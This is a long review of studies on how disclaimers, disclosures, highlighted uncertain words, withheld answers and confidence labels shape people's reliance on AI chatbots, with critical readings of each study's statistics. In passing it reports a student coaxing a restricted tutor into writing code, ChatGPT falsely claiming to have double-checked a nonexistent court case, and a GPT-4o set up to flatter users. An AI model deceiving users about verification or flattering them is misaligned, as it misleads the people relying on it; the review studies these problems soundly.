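The researchers mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that were really toxic. The program had learned from Wikipedia comments. On new Wikipedia comments, participants' choices made it more precise than it was alone, and more precise than the control group's rules. On Reddit comments, where the program was much less accurate, their choices again improved its precision but did not beat the simple keyword rules.

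This is weaker evidence than it seems that people can recognize where a model is reliable. Most participants chose slurs and swear words, and comments containing them are more likely to be toxic regardless of the program. Restricting the program to those comments would raise its precision even if participants had learned nothing about its strengths. The comparison with simple keyword rules is more informative, and its result depended on how good the program already was.

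Lai and colleagues showed participants the model's labels but not its accuracy. Some participants also saw the words behind each label, and some of that group saw a list of the 15 words the model used most often. On Reddit, people with the list chose rules that together were less precise than the control group's. The list probably led them to pick common swear words that Reddit users often write without malice. Here, information about how the model works made people's choices worse because they took it as a hint about where to trust the model.

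The software enforces these rules, so nobody has to remember where a model is weak, as they do with the lessons. A shop could similarly have a chatbot answer questions about opening hours and staff answer questions about refunds. But the model then does nothing outside the chosen area, even where it would have been right.

### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

Several newer studies tested disclosures that are easier to write than a list of weak areas. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave students on a Canadian university's database course a tutor based on GPT-4, and 199 of them completed the assignment. Before using the tutor, one group read its system prompt, the full instructions the researchers had given the model. A second read a short summary explaining that the tutor would offer hints and learning strategies but no code or direct solutions. A third read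 an unrelated text. The researchers did not tell any group how often the tutor was right.

The students answered one difficult question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled the question badly, and scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while students' confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Neither disclosure clearly affected the scores or how many answers students changed. The group that had read the full instructions gained less confidence than the group that had read the unrelated text, which was a better response to this tutor. But the researchers scored only one question, so they can't tell whether the students would also have doubted good advice.

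Students who read either disclosure expected the tutor to be more helpful than before, and lowered their ratings more sharply after using it. The full instructions led more students to begin by putting the question in their own words instead of pasting it in. At least one student treated the restrictions as a challenge and got the tutor to write code. Half the students also had a tutor that reminded them to check its answers, and their scores fell less, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Bo and colleagues asked what else students wanted to know, many asked for information the disclosures had left out, such as "statistics on its accuracy".

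### Presenting a model as a machine, a tool or a companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested even more general messages. They made three videos, each under five minutes long. One explained how language models produce text, one presented them as tools and explained which tasks they are suited to, and one presented them as companions with intentions of their own. A first experiment with 470 people measured only beliefs. The companion video led people to credit language models with more thought and emotion. People who watched the tool video, which is the closest to capability disclosure, reported more trust than those who watched the companion video (4.8 against 4.3 out of 7), with the other groups in between.

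A second experiment, with 604 people, measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of responses the researchers prepared using GPT-4o. Half the responses were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants agreed with about 75% of the responses regardless of which video they had seen, if any, so the differences in trust did not lead to differences in overall reliance.

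The machine video's one effect on behaviour was that people who had seen it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% across all participants. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. But half of the self-contradictory responses in this experiment were correct, so a contradiction was no sign of a wrong answer, and rejecting more of them did not make people's reliance more appropriate. Outside the laboratory, it would if models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong. That seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

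### Showing quality metrics to educators

In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026), twelve specialists who build educational software compared 30 pairs of chatbot responses to students and chose the better response in each. The responses came from five versions of the chatbot's instructions. For half the pairs, the screen also showed whether each response had failed any of 20 automatic checks for problems such as unsupported claims, poor readability and giving the answer away. The check results were about single responses rather than the areas where a model is weak.

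The researchers measured choices, not trust in the chatbot. Agreement between the specialists rose from 0.40 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but remained well below the usual standard of 0.67. When the specialists could see the checks, they also tended to prefer responses that had failed fewer checks, but this shift is not significant by the paper's own rule because the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap.

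Agreement would also have risen if everyone had followed the same misleading checks. The experiment had no measure of which responses were better for students apart from the checks and the specialists' opinions, so it cannot establish that the choices improved. Some specialists ignored the checks that conflicted with their instructions for judging, and one stopped trusting a check after disagreeing with how it worked. A language model carried out several of the checks, so users had to judge the reliability of a second AI as well as the first. Four of the twelve specialists had also helped design the checks or how they were displayed, so they were unusually well prepared to use them.

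### Why a list of weak areas is hard to provide

None of these studies gave ordinary users a current chatbot's success rates by task and then measured whether they relied on it more appropriately. Such experiments seem to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Commercial chatbots also show little of this information in their interfaces. For example, Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, note that in January 2026 the opening screen of the chatbot Claude used the smallest type on the page for its warning about mistakes. Developers do publish benchmark results, but Ibrahim and colleagues ask what 85% accuracy on MMLU would mean to an everyday user, and call for simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform.

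Someone must first find the model's weak areas, which is difficult even with good data. Mozannar and colleagues tested their search on simulated people and AI systems whose strengths they had set, so they knew which regions it should find. They scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search scored 0.02 on driving photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. Rival methods scored little better on the photographs and worse on the questions. Rules can still be useful when their boundaries are wrong. On the real driving photographs, following ten rules exactly would have produced fewer errors than either people or the AI alone. But a user can't tell from reading a rule how inaccurate its boundaries are.

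Good advice about when to use a model also depends on the user's own skill at the task. The card in the traffic-light study gave people's average accuracy as 72%, but participants in the main study scored 78.5% on their own. That was as good as the AI, so the card wrongly implied that they were worse. The mismatch could be far larger with a chatbot, since tax lawyers and people filing their first return would read the same advice.

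Telling people about a weak area also does little good unless they can recognize it. According to the card, the traffic-light detector was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights, 86% of those with none and only 62% of those with one to four. Users couldn't apply these figures directly, because they would first have to know whether the photograph contained a traffic light, which was what they were trying to find out. They could have inferred that the detector tended to miss lights when there were few, and so trusted it less when it reported none, but that takes some thought. A description is more usable if it refers to something people can see before they know the answer, such as the time of day or the subject of a question.

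Some weaknesses may have no simple description. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, warning users about hard problems would not have helped, because GPT-3.5 failed about as often on easy ones. Users also can't always be relied on to find the pattern themselves. In an earlier study by some of the researchers who ran the traffic-light experiment, participants had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately.

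For each new model, the developer has to test the model again and find out how people use it, since the value of a rule depends on both. Out-of-date advice could be worse than none, because a list of an older model's strengths could mislead users, as the update that introduced new errors did in Bansal and colleagues' game. Advice can also go out of date if people start using the same model for something else, as when Lai and colleagues moved their program from Wikipedia to Reddit.

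General lessons about AI avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the strengths of one model, but their results so far are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that such a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 trial in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice from ChatGPT. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and how to write better prompts. The training improved the AI's advice because the AI repeated people's wrong rankings back to them less often. However, people's mistakes could still carry over into the AI's answers, and when they did, people did worse on the task.

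## Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers compared

Developers who can't say where a model is weak can still change how they present its answers. They can add a reminder to check, highlight the doubtful words, or leave out the final answer so that users have to work it out. Researchers had mostly tested these methods separately, on different tasks, which makes it hard to tell which works best. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues compared all three on the same questions, with advice from the same model, GPT-4o.

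### The questions and the three remedies

The researchers recruited 400 people online and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant answered four questions, first alone and then after seeing the chatbot's advice, and earned a small bonus for correct answers at both stages. The researchers prepared the advice beforehand and randomly chose whether each participant saw good or bad advice on each question. About a quarter saw plain advice, and the rest saw advice with one of the three remedies.

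Two of the questions were logic puzzles from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each had five options and required careful reading but no knowledge of law. The other two required estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed glass jar. The true counts were 403 and 856, and the chatbot's estimates ranged from far too low to far too high.

Every answer ended with the same disclaimer, whether the advice was right or wrong. It began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", then warned that the chatbot might not know the user's whole situation.

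For the highlighting, the researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. They shaded tokens red if the probability was below about 37%, and pink if it was between 37% and 61%. Every page with advice included a reminder that red meant "uncertain" and pink meant "slightly uncertain", but no explanation of how the researchers had measured uncertainty.

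The researchers withheld the answer to a logic puzzle by instructing the model to argue for one option without stating it. For the jars, they deleted the last step of the chatbot's calculation, so participants had to do the final sum themselves.

### How the researchers scored reliance

Bo and colleagues counted only the decisions in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Each of these decisions has one of four outcomes. If the advice would have helped, the participant either follows it ($PL$, for positive reliance on the language model) or wrongly ignores it ($NS$, for negative self-reliance). If the advice would not have helped, the participant either rightly ignores it ($PS$) or wrongly follows it ($NL$). The three measures are

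$$\text{RLR} = \frac{PL}{PL+NS} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{PS}{PS+NL} \qquad \text{ARR} = \frac{\text{RLR}}{1-\text{RSR}}$$

Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of helpful advice that people follow, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of unhelpful advice that they reject. The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is RLR divided by the share of unhelpful advice that people follow. A ratio of 1 means that people follow helpful and unhelpful advice equally often.

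On the logic puzzles, following the advice means switching to the chatbot's option. Estimates need a different rule because people can move part of the way. The researchers used the weight of advice:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 300, sees the chatbot suggest 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. The researchers counted a participant as relying on the advice if the weight was above a cutoff, which they set in turn at 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. Inaccurate advice on the jars could still be helpful if it was closer to the truth than the participant's own guess.

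These are the results for the puzzles, and for the jars at the middle cutoff. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the rate of following helpful advice minus the rate of following unhelpful advice.

| | RLR | RSR | ARR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic puzzles** | | | | |
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 10 |
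| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62* | 27 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62* | 1.35 | 14 |
| Withheld answer | 0.58 | 0.63* | 1.54 | 21 |
| **Jars** | | | | |
| Plain advice | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 19 |
| Disclaimer | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 21 |
| Highlighting | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.37 | 22 |
| Withheld answer | 0.45 | 0.55* | 1.01 | 0 |

### The disclaimer did best, on one task

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic puzzles (p = .04). Highlighting words and withholding answers helped people reject bad advice on the puzzles, but people also followed less of the good advice, though the drops were not statistically significant. On the jars, no remedy significantly improved the ratio at any of the three cutoffs.

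As in the example with 100 answers, a ratio of this kind can rise just because people follow all advice less often. That did not happen with the disclaimer on the puzzles, where people followed more of the good advice (71% instead of 66%) and less of the bad (44% instead of 56%).

Highlighting does much worse on the same check. Its ratio on the puzzles rose from 1.17 to 1.35, but people followed good advice 14 points less often and bad advice 18 points less often, so the difference between the two rates grew by only 4 points. The ratio can also be misleading for the disclaimer. On the jars, at the strictest cutoff, which counts only people who adopted almost exactly the chatbot's number, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.45 to 1.91. That increase is as large as the disclaimer's on the puzzles, but mostly because people followed less advice of both kinds. They followed 39% of the good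 advice instead of 47%, and 21% of the bad instead of 32%.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the puzzle results imply that highlighting improves decisions only when the chatbot is wrong in more than about 44% of its disagreements with the user (14 divided by 14 + 18). For withheld answers, the figure is about 30%. The researchers planted errors in about half the advice on the puzzles, which makes both remedies look more helpful than they would if errors were rarer.

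In the jar task, withholding the answer seems to have left people unable to tell good advice from bad. At the middle cutoff, they followed 45% of the good advice and 45% of the bad. Bo and colleagues suggest that people who were satisfied with their own guess didn't think the extra sum was worth the effort. That effort discourages people from using advice, whether it is good or bad.

### How much weight the result can bear

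Participants got 36.0% of the logic puzzles right alone and 46.1% after seeing the chatbot's advice, with no significant differences between the conditions. They would have got about 50% by copying the chatbot every time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's, they would have got 62.1%, 16 points more than they did.

The disclaimer's success also depends on few decisions. The chatbot was right and the participant wrong in about 26% of cases (62.1 minus 36.0), or roughly 52 of the 200 puzzle answers in each condition. The rise from 66% to 71% in following good advice is therefore a difference of two or three decisions. If about seven more people had rejected good advice, the disclaimer would have looked like the withheld answers, which reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. All of these decisions concerned the same two puzzles.

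The statistical tests also leave room for doubt. The paper compares the remedies with plain advice 36 times across the three measures, the two tasks and the three cutoffs, without correcting for the number of tests. If no remedy had any effect, about two of the 36 p-values would still fall below .05 by chance. The tests also appear to be one-sided, since the paper reports p = .5 for two conditions with identical rates, where a two-sided test would give a value near 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the disclaimer's p-value of .04, putting it above the usual .05 threshold. The gain in self-reliance from withheld answers on the puzzles has stronger statistical support (p = .002), but a gain in self-reliance alone can come from general caution.

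The disclaimer may still have worked. It was the easiest remedy to understand, and people spent about as long on the advice as they did without it. They took significantly longer with highlighting and withheld answers, and on the jar puzzle, withholding the answer nearly doubled their time relative to their first attempt. But the evidence for the disclaimer is a single result that did not recur on the second task, so the experiment is worth repeating with more puzzles before expecting much from disclaimers.

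### Confidence rose after wrong decisions

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, before and after the advice. On the puzzles, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the chatbot than when they made the right one (p = .02). Among the individual conditions, the difference was statistically significant only for highlighting.

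Bo and colleagues take the larger rise in confidence after wrong decisions as a sign of poor calibration, but the mix of decisions may explain part of it. Switching to the chatbot's answer tended to raise people's confidence more than rejecting it did, and switches made up a larger share of the wrong decisions than of the right ones. Confidence could therefore rise more after wrong decisions even if people who switched were equally confident in good and bad advice.

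A fairer comparison includes only people who switched. Among them, those who had seen the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = .04). No other condition showed this difference. The disclaimer may have made people read the advice more critically, though this result comes from the same few decisions. In the jar task, people in the withheld-answer condition gained more confidence after right decisions than wrong ones, but not among those who had followed the advice.

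All three remedies made people rate the chatbot as less helpful. Highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate, and made them less likely to say its advice had increased their confidence. Highlighting therefore damaged people's opinion of the chatbot most, but it did little to help them tell good advice from bad.

### Why an improbable word may be correct

A token's probability is how likely the model is to write it next, given the text so far, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true. Highlighting based on token probabilities may therefore have less of an advantage over a disclaimer than it seems to, even though it points to particular words instead of casting doubt on everything.

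Suppose a model always gives 400 as the number of chickpeas in a jar, but is equally likely to write "about", "roughly" or "approximately" before it. Each word has a probability of 33%, so whichever one the model writes will appear in red, although the count is not in doubt. Conversely, if a model learned from many texts that repeat a common misconception, the false words may be highly probable and stay unshaded.

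Another difficulty is that the researchers planted errors by controlling which answer the chatbot recommended. If a model is told to defend option B, "B" becomes a probable word whether or not it is correct. The shading could then mark improbable wording but not the fact that the recommended option was wrong. The weak result for highlighting is therefore evidence against this way of choosing what to shade, but it doesn't show that people ignore highlights that mark real errors.

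### Highlighting likely edits in computer code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had already compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. They asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers were likely to edit.

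To find the likely edits, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same programs. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six people who worked on a task had changed. They set the cutoff for improbable tokens so that both methods highlighted almost the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters).

The two methods marked very different things. In one program, Codex had used `end`, which isn't a Python command, and had given the function the wrong name. The probability method left both errors unmarked but highlighted `def`, the standard keyword that begins a function. In another program, an extra zero was the only thing programmers needed to delete to pass the tests. The edit method highlighted only the zero, while the probability method highlighted correct words such as `if` and `return`.

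| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers worked significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference narrowly missed significance. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly, so the study does not clearly show that highlights improved the code. Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit on any measure in the study.

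The programmers mostly ignored highlights that didn't point to anything worth changing. They left 74% of the highlighted improbable tokens as they were, compared with 77% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For likely edits, the share they left unchanged fell from 54% without highlighting to 35% with it. One participant said the highlights on improbable tokens were so frequent that they were "noise".

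Highlighting likely edits had an unusual advantage here. The researchers had watched people correct the same programs, so the highlights were close to an answer key, and no company has one for code that a model has just written. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could train a general version on records of how programmers edit AI-written code, but this experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be.

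Even near-perfect highlights carry a risk. Deleting the extra zero was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one rare case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who had the zero highlighted submitted the program with this bug. About as many did so in the other conditions, but those with the highlight submitted sooner. They may have assumed that the rest of the program was fine because nothing else was highlighted.

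### Highlighting numbers in search results

The strongest result in favour of highlighting comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), which used token probabilities. Participants chose the better of two cars for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. In the first experiment, with 90 people, those who searched with GPT-3.5 took about half as long as those who used an ordinary search engine and did equally well on easy comparisons. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, only 47% of the GPT-3.5 group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine group.

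In a second experiment, 120 people used a search tool based on the older GPT-3, because the researchers could not see token probabilities in GPT-3.5. One group saw plain answers, another saw measurements coloured red if their probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher, and a third saw only the red colouring. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 58% of those with both colours and 53% of those with red alone. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was high in all groups.

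People treated red highlighting as a reason to search again. Among those who saw colours and began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy task before it. With plain answers, only 2 of 19 did so on either task. Checking more when the answer is more likely to be wrong is a good response to a warning.

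Several features of the experiment made that response easier than it would normally be. The tool coloured only the measurements, so participants did not have to interpret red on words like "roughly". The researchers also controlled where the red appeared by giving GPT-3 the correct measurements in advance for everything except the first search on the difficult task, so wrong numbers usually had low probabilities and right ones had high probabilities. This also meant that a second search would usually return the right numbers. With only two cars to choose from, 53% and 58% are close to chance, although participants who saw plain answers did far worse than chance because the tool misled them.

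Spatharioti and colleagues therefore show that people can make good use of a warning that is usually correct when checking is easy. The experiment does not show how they would react to frequent false alarms, because correct answers rarely carried red numbers. In the comparison by Bo and colleagues, however, the highlights did not reliably mark errors, and the researchers asked participants not to consult other sources, so they could only think harder about a red word.

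### The warnings that chatbots carry

Commercial chatbots use disclaimers, but much shorter ones. In 2023, ChatGPT's disclaimer read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The programmer Simon Willison called this clearly inadequate, because ChatGPT also generates made-up details that support its mistakes, including, in one case, a claim to have double-checked a court case that did not exist. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*, from 2025, gives the newer wording as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In June 2025, TechSparx, a software developer's website, quoted a similar line from Claude's chat window asking users to double-check cited sources.

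The companies' help pages are more specific. OpenAI advises people to treat ChatGPT's output as a first draft and always verify quotes and data. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. These pages come closer to disclosing what the models can and can't do, because they name the kinds of content that need checking, but people see them only if they look for them.

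The disclaimer that did well on the logic puzzles is weak evidence of how well these notices work. It was part of every answer, directly below the advice, and no participant saw it more than four times, whereas a regular user may see the line in a chat window thousands of times. Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, and they warn of alarm fatigue, in which people ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. A model's warning will be unfounded more often as the model becomes more accurate.

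There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens with chatbots. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports signs of "banner blindness" in a survey of 52 people, who rated short advisory texts with or without a disclaimer. Its evidence is that people rated the influence of a banner above texts about AI at 3.11 out of 5, nearly the same as the 3.12 they gave when there was no disclaimer. The second figure casts doubt on the whole measure, because people can't have been influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on the ratings.

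A much larger experiment tested banners that stayed above the chat throughout a conversation. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying the chatbot was an AI and not human had no detectable effect on any measure. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly lowered people's trust. It did not reliably make them less sure they had been in the right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the margins of error do not rule out a small benefit.

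That experiment concerned flattery rather than factual mistakes, and personal conflicts have no correct answer to check against, so it can't show whether reliance became more appropriate. It also lasted only one conversation, so the plain banner can't have failed because people had seen it for weeks. It may have failed because it told them something they already knew. To find out whether users stop noticing a warning, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and plant occasional errors.

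Bo and colleagues mention two ways to keep a disclaimer effective for longer: varying how it appears in the conversation, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second requires a usable estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong, which the probabilities of single words do not provide.

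## Confidence labels beneath chatbot answers

The simplest way to show users how likely an answer is to be wrong is to put a confidence label under it, such as "high confidence", "low confidence" or a percentage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users about such labels, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

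### What "85% confident" means to users

The interviewees were 16 to 29 years old and used AI tools at least weekly. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a chatbot discussing the side effects of a medication, with high confidence in one answer and low confidence in the next. Some mock-ups gave the confidence levels in words and others as percentages ("85%" and "30%").

All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some read 85% as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One took high confidence as proof that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

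Researchers use "model confidence" to mean the chance that an answer is right, but a user could read an 85% label in other ways, which affect what they check. If 85% is the share of the answer that is accurate, an answer with ten statements probably contains one or two errors, which the user has to find. If it measures agreement with the source, a faithful summary of a bad website would score 100%. If it proves that the chatbot has checked its answer, the user doesn't need to check it.

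Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because they seemed more exact, though some objected that a percentage is vague unless the chatbot explains where the number comes from. Several would have used the label to decide whether to look further or, as one put it, "how much research I should put in myself".

In the survey, 94.7% of people said they verified chatbot answers some of the time but not always, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. These figures are self-reported, and the 94.7% includes both people who rarely check and people who usually do. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods, though TechRadar's *Ask ChatGPT ‘What are you unsure about?’* recommends something similar. Still, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot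 was not confident about health advice, and 59% thought so for everyday questions.

### An experiment with random labels

Each participant in the experiment studied one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol to take. The researchers prepared a right and a wrong answer to each question. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day, another multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, and the third gave a starting dose five times too high.

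One group saw only the answer, and another also saw icons for its sources. The other four groups saw a signal of high or low confidence:

- a short text label below the answer
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons together with wording in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions.

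The researchers assigned these signals at random, so wrong answers were about as likely as right ones to carry high confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. These are the averages for everyone who saw a confidence signal:

| | Rated accuracy | Change in trust after learning the truth |
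|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 | −0.57 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 | −0.41 |
| Right answer | 3.77 | +0.45 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 | −1.42 |

A randomly assigned high-confidence label raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect is statistically clear but small, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.007). Whether the answer was actually right made about the same difference to the ratings.

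The analysis found no sign that labels worked differently on right and wrong answers, which suggests that the effects of the label and of correctness add up. If so, people rated a wrong answer labeled high confidence about as accurate as a right answer labeled low confidence. On the same assumption, a rough estimate is that perfect labels would have led people to rate right answers about 0.3 points higher than wrong ones, and would have raised the AUC of their ratings from about 0.55 to 0.59. The ratings would still have been a poor guide to which answers were right.

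The choice of design mattered even less. Before people learned whether the answers were right, text labels led to the most trust and percentages the least, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. None of the four designs with a confidence signal clearly increased the difference between people's accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers.

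The differences in trust between designs disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust then depended heavily on correctness, with a gap of 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. This is not evidence against labels, because they are meant for users who don't yet know whether an answer is right, and users often never find out.

People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whichever display they saw. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence signals had less influence on medical questions, where people most want them. The evidence for this is weak because the effect of high or low confidence on rated accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

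### Do people punish confident mistakes?

Trust fell more after high-confidence answers (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41 points), an effect size of 0.11 standard deviations. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident mistake harshly because the label raised their expectations, so chatbots may do better to understate their confidence. The interviews were consistent with this explanation; one person said that a wrong answer with high confidence would make them "very mad" and probably lead them to stop using AI.

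However, trust can fall further just because it started higher. Suppose trust starts at 3.5 with a high-confidence label and 3.35 with a low-confidence one, then falls to 2.9 in both groups. The fall is larger in the first group, but the label has done no lasting damage. The size of the fall also depended slightly on the combination of label and correctness. This may mean that people lose extra trust after confident mistakes, but it explained only about 0.1% of the variation. Understating confidence can also mislead people, who rated correct answers as less accurate when they carried a low-confidence label.

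The experiment measures how strongly people react to a label they have no particular reason to believe. It can't show whether accurate labels would improve decisions, because the labels carried no information and participants made no decisions. Participants also had no chance to learn from experience how reliable a "high confidence" label was. Seeing several answers might make a label more noticeable, but the one available comparison suggests the effect would still be modest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the same people made decisions with both high and low AI certainty. When the AI's certainty was high, they were more confident in their decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

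### Learning to use accurate scores

People are much better at judging whether an AI is right when its confidence scores are informative and they can practise. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

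The AI was simulated and gave the right answer 70% of the time. Its confidence scores ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. People correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong 89% of the time. Accepting every answer would have made them correct 70% of the time, and the best possible use of the scores would have raised that to about 91%.

Strictly speaking, these scores weren't calibrated, since every answer with a score above 55% was right, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. The scores were useful because they separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUC of about 0.96.

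Another group saw five wrong answers with high confidence scores after the first ten questions. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group without these errors, and for the rest of the game they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five right answers with low confidence scores lowered bets less but still cut earnings to 4.2 cents per question. In a further experiment, people who had seen five confident errors eventually judged the AI almost as accurately as the control group did (90% correct against 92%), but they kept betting less. Some caution was reasonable, since they couldn't know the confident errors had stopped.

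People can also learn to correct scores that are consistently too high. For *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right in 50 answers about which colour of moving dots was more numerous. The numbers of dots were equal, so the confidence score was the only clue to whether the AI would count as right. In one version, right answers typically scored around 88% and wrong ones around 50%, so a score of 65% suggested an error. Participants judged 55% of answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. They improved about as much when the scores were too low. When higher scores meant a greater chance of error, 44% of participants judged no more than 60% of the later answers correctly.

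With enough feedback, poor calibration is a smaller problem than poor discrimination, because users can learn that answers labeled "80%" are correct only 60% of the time. But participants in both experiments learned the truth immediately after every answer, which chatbot users rarely do.

Without that feedback, most people accept the scores as accurate. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high. They adopted its advice more often than people with the well-calibrated AI (70% against 57%), but their accuracy improved less (7 points against 12).

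In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants feedback and told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. But they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. Telling people that the scores were wrong had much the same drawback as a general warning. The results may differ from those of the dot experiment partly because people could rely on their own opinion of a photograph but not of the dots.

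### How informative are a chatbot's own scores?

The simulated scores separated right answers from wrong ones far better than a chatbot's scores are likely to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a more realistic test, using real confidence scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of the model's responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about each response as a whole.

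People who saw the bar accepted 77% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 82% and 47% for people who didn't, so if anything they were worse at telling the two apart. Overall agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the bar may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. It did make people slightly less confident in their own answers. The researchers deliberately didn't select responses with good scores, because they wanted to test scores as models produce them, including high confidence in wrong answers.

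Newer models' ratings of their own confidence can provide some useful information. *VIALS* (2026), a test of how well models interpret images from the life sciences, had nine models rate their confidence in each answer. For seven of them, high-confidence answers were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than their other answers. The other two gave too few lower ratings for a comparison, so a label based on their ratings would read "high confidence" nearly every time.

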